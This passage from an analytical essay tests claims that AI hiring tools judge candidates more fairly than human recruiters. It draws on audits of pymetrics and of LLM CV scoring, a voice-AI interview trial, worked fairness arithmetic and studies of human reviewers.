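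The students were working with Mackereth and her colleague Eleanor Drage. For *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), Drage and Mackereth had studied the promises in vendors' websites and white papers, chiefly those of Retorio, myInterview and HireVue, and reached four conclusions. The vendors treat gender and race as attributes they can remove from a person, when these are systems of power that shape people's lives. Employers who leave diversity to software may entrench inequality because they neglect the problems in their own organisations. Supposedly neutral scoring hides the observer's power over the observed and continues an old practice of classifying people by race and gender. Finally, the tools help to create the "ideal candidate" that vendors say they find, by associating certain words with certain bodies.

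The conclusion about removing gender and race is the most damaging to Chamorro-Premuzic's remedy. A developer who finds a proxy can look for better data, but if gender affects how people learn to speak and present themselves, no dataset will be free of it. But this applies equally to human interviewers, so it doesn't show that software is less fair than they are. The warning about neglected problems is sensible, though an employer could buy a tool and also reform its culture. Drage and Mackereth studied how vendors market the products, not how the products work, so their paper is better evidence of what vendors promise than of what the tools do. One vendor, HireVue, had already stopped using AI to analyse video after an outside audit, and now analyses keywords.

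### How much accuracy to expect

Chamorro-Premuzic's figure of "70 or 75%" accuracy can be compared with these validities. Suppose half the candidates would be good at the job and the employer chooses half. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line (a bivariate normal model), the share of chosen candidates who are good is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the validity and the arcsine is in radians. East Carolina University's *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* applies the formula to the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. A father of above-average height has a son of above-average height 63 per cent of the time. A structured interview predicts job performance about as well as that.

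| Selection method | Validity | Share of those chosen who are good |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 0 | 50% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Six methods combined | 0.61 | 71% |
| Needed to reach 75% | 0.71 | 75% |

The six methods are a structured interview, a cognitive ability test, an integrity test, a measure of conscientiousness, a scored life history and a test of judgement in workplace situations. An employer who used all of them could reach the bottom of Chamorro-Premuzic's range, but a structured interview alone falls 6 points short of it. He didn't say how he measured accuracy, and the numbers would change with a different share of good candidates. The validities are also somewhat higher than an employer would usually see when comparing scores with its own managers' ratings, because Sackett and colleagues correct them for errors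 in the measurement of performance.

### Testing for adverse impact

Because these methods are imperfect, somebody has to check who gets rejected. Chamorro-Premuzic told The Naked Scientists that ethical AI needs competent people to oversee it and test it for bias and adverse impact. He added that people can always work out how an algorithm reached a decision, and that the human brain is the only true black box. "Always" is too strong, since even developers struggle to explain large neural networks and many vendors keep their methods secret. But an employer can measure a tool's pass rates without knowing how it works. It can run thousands of old applications through the tool, change one detail and run them again, which nobody can do with an interviewer.

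In January 2025, the US government removed its 2022 guidance on AI in hiring, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. That left employers with less official help, though the guidance had only restated their existing duty not to discriminate.

A harder problem is that a tool usually cannot pass every reasonable test of fairness. One test is calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same chance of success, whatever group they belong to. If 80 per cent of high-scoring men succeed, 80 per cent of high-scoring women should too. Another is equal error rates, which requires the tool to be as likely to reject a good candidate, and as likely to pass a poor one, among women as among men.

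In this invented case, 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women succeed by the employer's measure, and the tool passes everyone with a high score.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Would succeed | 180 | 120 |
| Get a high score and pass | 200 | 100 |
| High scorers who would succeed | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Low scorers who would succeed | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Good candidates rejected | 20 of 180 (11%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |
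| Poor candidates passed | 40 of 120 (33%) | 20 of 180 (11%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet it rejects good female candidates at three times the rate of good male candidates. The impact ratio for women is 0.5. The employer could cut the rejection rate for good female candidates to 11 per cent by passing two-thirds of the low-scoring women at random. But it would then pass 70 per cent of the women who would fail, compared with 33 per cent of the men who would fail, and only 46 per cent of the women it passed would succeed.

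Better programming cannot remove this conflict, because it is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who would succeed, *t* the share of its good candidates who pass, and *v* the share of those passed who succeed. The share of its poor candidates who pass must then be

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same for men and women but *p* is not, the result must differ. The exceptions are a tool that never passes a poor candidate, which does not exist in hiring, and a tool that passes no good candidates. An employer therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more. Chamorro-Premuzic recommends testing but gives no rule for choosing.

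An employer can sometimes make the choice easier by finding another set of tests that predicts about as well and rejects fewer people from one group. Sackett and colleagues calculate that dropping the ability test from the six methods lowers their combined validity only from 0.61 to 0.56. In the model above, that means 69 good people in every 100 chosen instead of 71. Under the older estimates, validity would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.46, so many employers had reason to think that increasing diversity would make their predictions much less accurate.

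All these calculations assume that the employer's measure of success is accurate. If only 40 per cent of women succeed because managers give them the poorer sales territories, the tool will treat the effect of the territories as a fact about the women. A calibration test that uses the same sales records will not detect the error.

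## Whether algorithms judge talent more fairly than people

No tool can pass every test of fairness, so Chamorro-Premuzic would judge one by comparing it with what the employer does now. In Fast Company Middle East, he and Berg wrote that AI "only needs to be better than what we have today". They wanted employers to check this by testing for bias and adverse impact. In *Building Ethical AI for Talent Management*, Chamorro-Premuzic, Pollie and Dattner (2020) concede that removing bias from AI is hard, but call it "far easier than removing it from humans themselves".

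It is reasonable to judge a hiring tool against human interviewers, because an employer who rejects a flawed tool goes back to interviewers who are also flawed. But most studies measure only the tool or only the people.

### The human baseline

The cleanest way to measure bias in recruitment is to send employers equally good fictitious applications under different names. Any consistent gap in callbacks is then due to the names. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 such applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large US companies. They found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

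That baseline reflects current hiring practice more than human judgement, since some of the companies probably used screening software. It also covers only the first stage of hiring for junior jobs. Chamorro-Premuzic thinks people judge worst when they choose leaders, but researchers can't test that by sending fictitious CVs to company boards.

### Evidence in his favour

In May 2022, researchers at the London School of Economics published a literature review that largely supported his view. According to LSE's *Artificial Intelligence job hiring outperforms human hiring*, AI filled more vacancies than human recruiters did and produced more diverse outcomes. It had limited success in predicting how people would perform once hired, but still did substantially better than humans. The review appeared six months before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence about the LLMs that now read applications. More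 diverse outcomes also aren't necessarily fairer, because they don't show whether the tools picked the people who would do the job best.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report a much larger test in the Philippines, run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs for American and European clients. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible, and each of these was randomly assigned to a human recruiter, to a voice AI called Anna, or to a choice between the two. Anna and the recruiters followed the same interview guide. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to make an offer.

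| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Only 15 per cent of the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviewees would get more offers. The AI was more thorough, covering at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half its interviews, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Most of the improvement in retention comes from the extra offers, since 56 per cent of the people offered a job in the AI group were still there after a month, compared with 53 per cent in the human group. Jabarian and Henkel's revised *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) adds that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

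This is good evidence for standardising interviews, as Chamorro-Premuzic recommends. But the AI only asked the questions and people made every hiring decision, so the findings aren't evidence that an algorithm judges people fairly. The offer and retention figures also combine men and women, so they can't show whether either sex was treated more fairly.

The only result on discrimination comes from a survey that 14 per cent of the invited applicants completed. Among respondents the AI interviewed, 3.30 per cent said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98 per cent of those a recruiter interviewed. The comparison rests on 62 people in the AI group and 22 in the human group. Feeling fairly treated matters, but applicants seldom know how anyone else was scored, so they cannot easily tell whether the scoring was fair.

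Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. Most of the leadership jobs that interest Chamorro-Premuzic fall outside that group.

### LLMs that score CVs

An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five LLMs score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). They assigned experience, education and skills at random and added names that suggested a gender and a race. All five LLMs scored women higher than equally qualified men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

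The gaps were small. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black men 0.30 points less than white men, and gave Black women 0.38 points more. If an employer takes forward everyone who scores at least 80, which about 35 per cent of applicants do, the researchers estimate that a Black man's chance falls by 1.4 percentage points and a Black woman's rises by 1.7. Suppose, then, that 35 per cent of white men pass:

- Black men's pass rate: 35% − 1.4% = 33.6%
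- Black women's pass rate: 35% + 1.7% = 36.7%
- Impact ratio for Black men: 33.6 ÷ 36.7 = 0.92

This is bias in the strict sense, since the qualifications were the same on average. But the impact ratio is well above the 0.8 warning line, so an employer who looked only at impact ratios would miss the bias.

Developers have since replaced all five models, and other audits found different patterns. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that LLMs slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect that developers overcorrected for bias during training. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the direction of the bias depended on the model and the CV. One version of Gemini marked down an underqualified candidate whenever the name suggested any race, while a version of Claude gave stronger CVs higher scores once they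 had a name. Employers therefore can't assume that a new model has the same bias as the last one, or that it has none.

An and colleagues did not ask recruiters to score the same CVs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the LLMs were worse than people. They also tested general-purpose models that nobody had trained on job performance. Chamorro-Premuzic could fairly reply that he doesn't recommend this kind of system, though employers can easily buy one.

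### A vendor's tool in real use

The strongest evidence about a working product comes from pymetrics, the game-based hiring test. One of Chamorro-Premuzic's co-authors on the 2020 article co-founded the company and was running it at the time. In the article, he and his co-authors argued that newer algorithms could overcome the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and urged employers to let credible outsiders audit their tools.

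Bommasani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, in effect carried out such an audit. Pymetrics gave them records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, and could not veto the findings. Applicants had played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5.

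The model was therefore trained to look for candidates who resembled employees the client had chosen. This comes close to what Chamorro-Premuzic recommends if the client chose its best performers, but if it chose the people its managers liked, the model learned the managers' preferences.

Across all positions, the tool recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which does not indicate adverse impact. But 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the tool had an adverse impact on Black people, and 15 per cent of Asian applicants' applications went to positions where it had an adverse impact on Asian people. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

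Pymetrics's own researchers had published only the pooled figures, which gave regulators no cause for concern. In a study the company funded, outside researchers had also inspected seven of its models and confirmed that it trained them to avoid adverse impact. Both reports may have been accurate. But a vendor who chooses which data to combine or which models to show can publish a true score that misleads the buyer. Even New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools appears to let vendors merge data from several employers. Employers can't rely on a vendor's fairness score until someone has repeated the test on their own vacancies.

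The Stanford researchers found adverse impact but could not establish bias, because they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. In Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), co-author Dan Jurafsky says the team doesn't know what caused the disparities. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* says that such tools "increase racial bias", but the study can't show an increase because it did not have recruiters screen the same applicants.

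The 11 per cent of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants and the 7 per cent in Kline's experiment measure different things, so they don't show that the algorithm was worse. Kline and colleagues sent out equally appealing applications, while the people who played the games may have differed in ways that mattered for the job.

### Rejection by every employer

Ten per cent of people who applied to four positions through pymetrics were recommended for none of them, as were 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, the average rate, the figures would have been about 3 per cent and one in 6,000.

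Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. Different models often gave similar weight to the same results. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, so a second application could only get the same answer as the first. Separate recruiters, with their own preferences and questions, would have given an applicant more of a second chance.

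Chamorro-Premuzic considers consistency an advantage of machines. In myHRfuture's *How AI Can Unlock Human Potential and Make Work More Meaningful*, he said that an interviewer may be hungover, or so happy about an Argentina win that he hires someone useless. He is right about a single employer, but if employers across a whole market use the same tool, its consistency means that nobody corrects its mistakes.

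Still, some of the repeated rejections were probably deserved. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate recruiters would also tend to agree about a very weak one. Bommasani and colleagues found that rejections in Kline's data looked independent, but Kline's team had designed its fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones.

When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every one passed at least 52. But people apply for only a few jobs. Applicants would have to try about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

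*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much passing a screen helps applicants who don't get the job. Variety among screening tools doesn't create vacancies, so each extra person who passes may displace someone else. But it does spread rejections across more people, which matters because long unemployment damages people's health and makes later employers less willing to hire them.

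### What a human reviewer adds

Many employers promise a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or can overrule the algorithm's recommendation. Chamorro-Premuzic told The Naked Scientists that people should ideally stay involved, but that adding them sometimes "increases the bias". He gave the example of reviewers who check a video tool's scores by watching the same recordings. He said, without citing a study, that the scores often become less accurate because the reviewers respond to race, class or attractiveness.

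Experiments at Monash University in Australia support part of this. Monash Business School's *How artificial intelligence is unmasking bias throughout the recruitment process* describes a test with 500 technology recruiters. The recruiters scored women lower than men when they knew applicants' gender. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid gender, and also when recruiters knew the gender but saw an AI's score as well. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments but not in the AI's.

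The unaided recruiters were biased, as Chamorro-Premuzic would expect, but those who saw the AI's score were not. Andreas Leibbrandt, who led the research, says they used the score as an "anchor". That helps only if the score is fair, since Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased after seeing a biased AI's answers. Bommasani and colleagues also cite Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis's 2024 study in a large company as evidence that people using algorithmic recommendations can discriminate more than people judging alone.

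A manager who trusts his instincts over a good hiring test may make worse hires. Bommasani and colleagues cite *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, among research suggesting that employers find better or less conventional candidates when they follow a hiring algorithm's advice. This supports Chamorro-Premuzic on accuracy, but a better hire doesn't prove that the process was fairer. Whether a reviewer should defer to the score depends on how good it is, which he can't learn from one candidate's file.

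In high-volume hiring, human reviewers may never see the applicants a screening tool wrongly rejects. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, and at the average rejection rate the tool would turn away about 1,000 of them, which recruiters were unlikely to look at. A reviewer who reads only the other 1,400 can reject more people but can't reverse the tool's mistaken rejections. Employers who want human review to catch unfair rejections need to give reviewers a random sample of the rejected applications, preferably with the scores hidden.

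### Who answers for a rejection

In the same 2022 interview, the presenter told Chamorro-Premuzic that a biased recruiter is easier to blame than a computer, and asked who should be held accountable when a low score keeps someone out of work. He disagreed and called the human brain the only true black box. He said an interviewer may sincerely believe they rejected a candidate for lacking confidence when the real reason was something else.

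He is right that interviewers' explanations are unreliable. But he was asked about accountability and answered about transparency. Researchers can inspect a model for patterns across many applicants, as the Stanford team did.

Explaining one decision is harder. Suppose a woman scores 0.49 and needs 0.51. A list of her reaction times and their weights in the model would fully explain how her score was calculated, but she still wouldn't know whether those reaction times have anything to do with the job.

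A rejected applicant can't contest the result with an explanation alone, even a good one. She also needs to see the evidence, and she needs someone with the authority to change the decision before another person gets the job. She can't reverse-engineer a model she has no access to. Lead author Rishi Bommasani told Stanford University that even researchers have "not really any way to get data" unless policy changes.

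Chamorro-Premuzic also wants applicants to consent to such tools, but refusing may mean giving up the job, or many jobs if many employers use the same vendor. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinion of the organisation, though a review that never reverses a decision could have the same effect.

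The law so far offers applicants only uncertain help. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him by race, age and disability in more than 100 applications. The judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. Dunham reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) that the judge was still considering in June whether Workday could also be liable under California law. Employers who use such tools remain liable too. The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and places duties on the companies that make and use them. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has delayed them, so in December 2026 applicants cannot yet rely on them.
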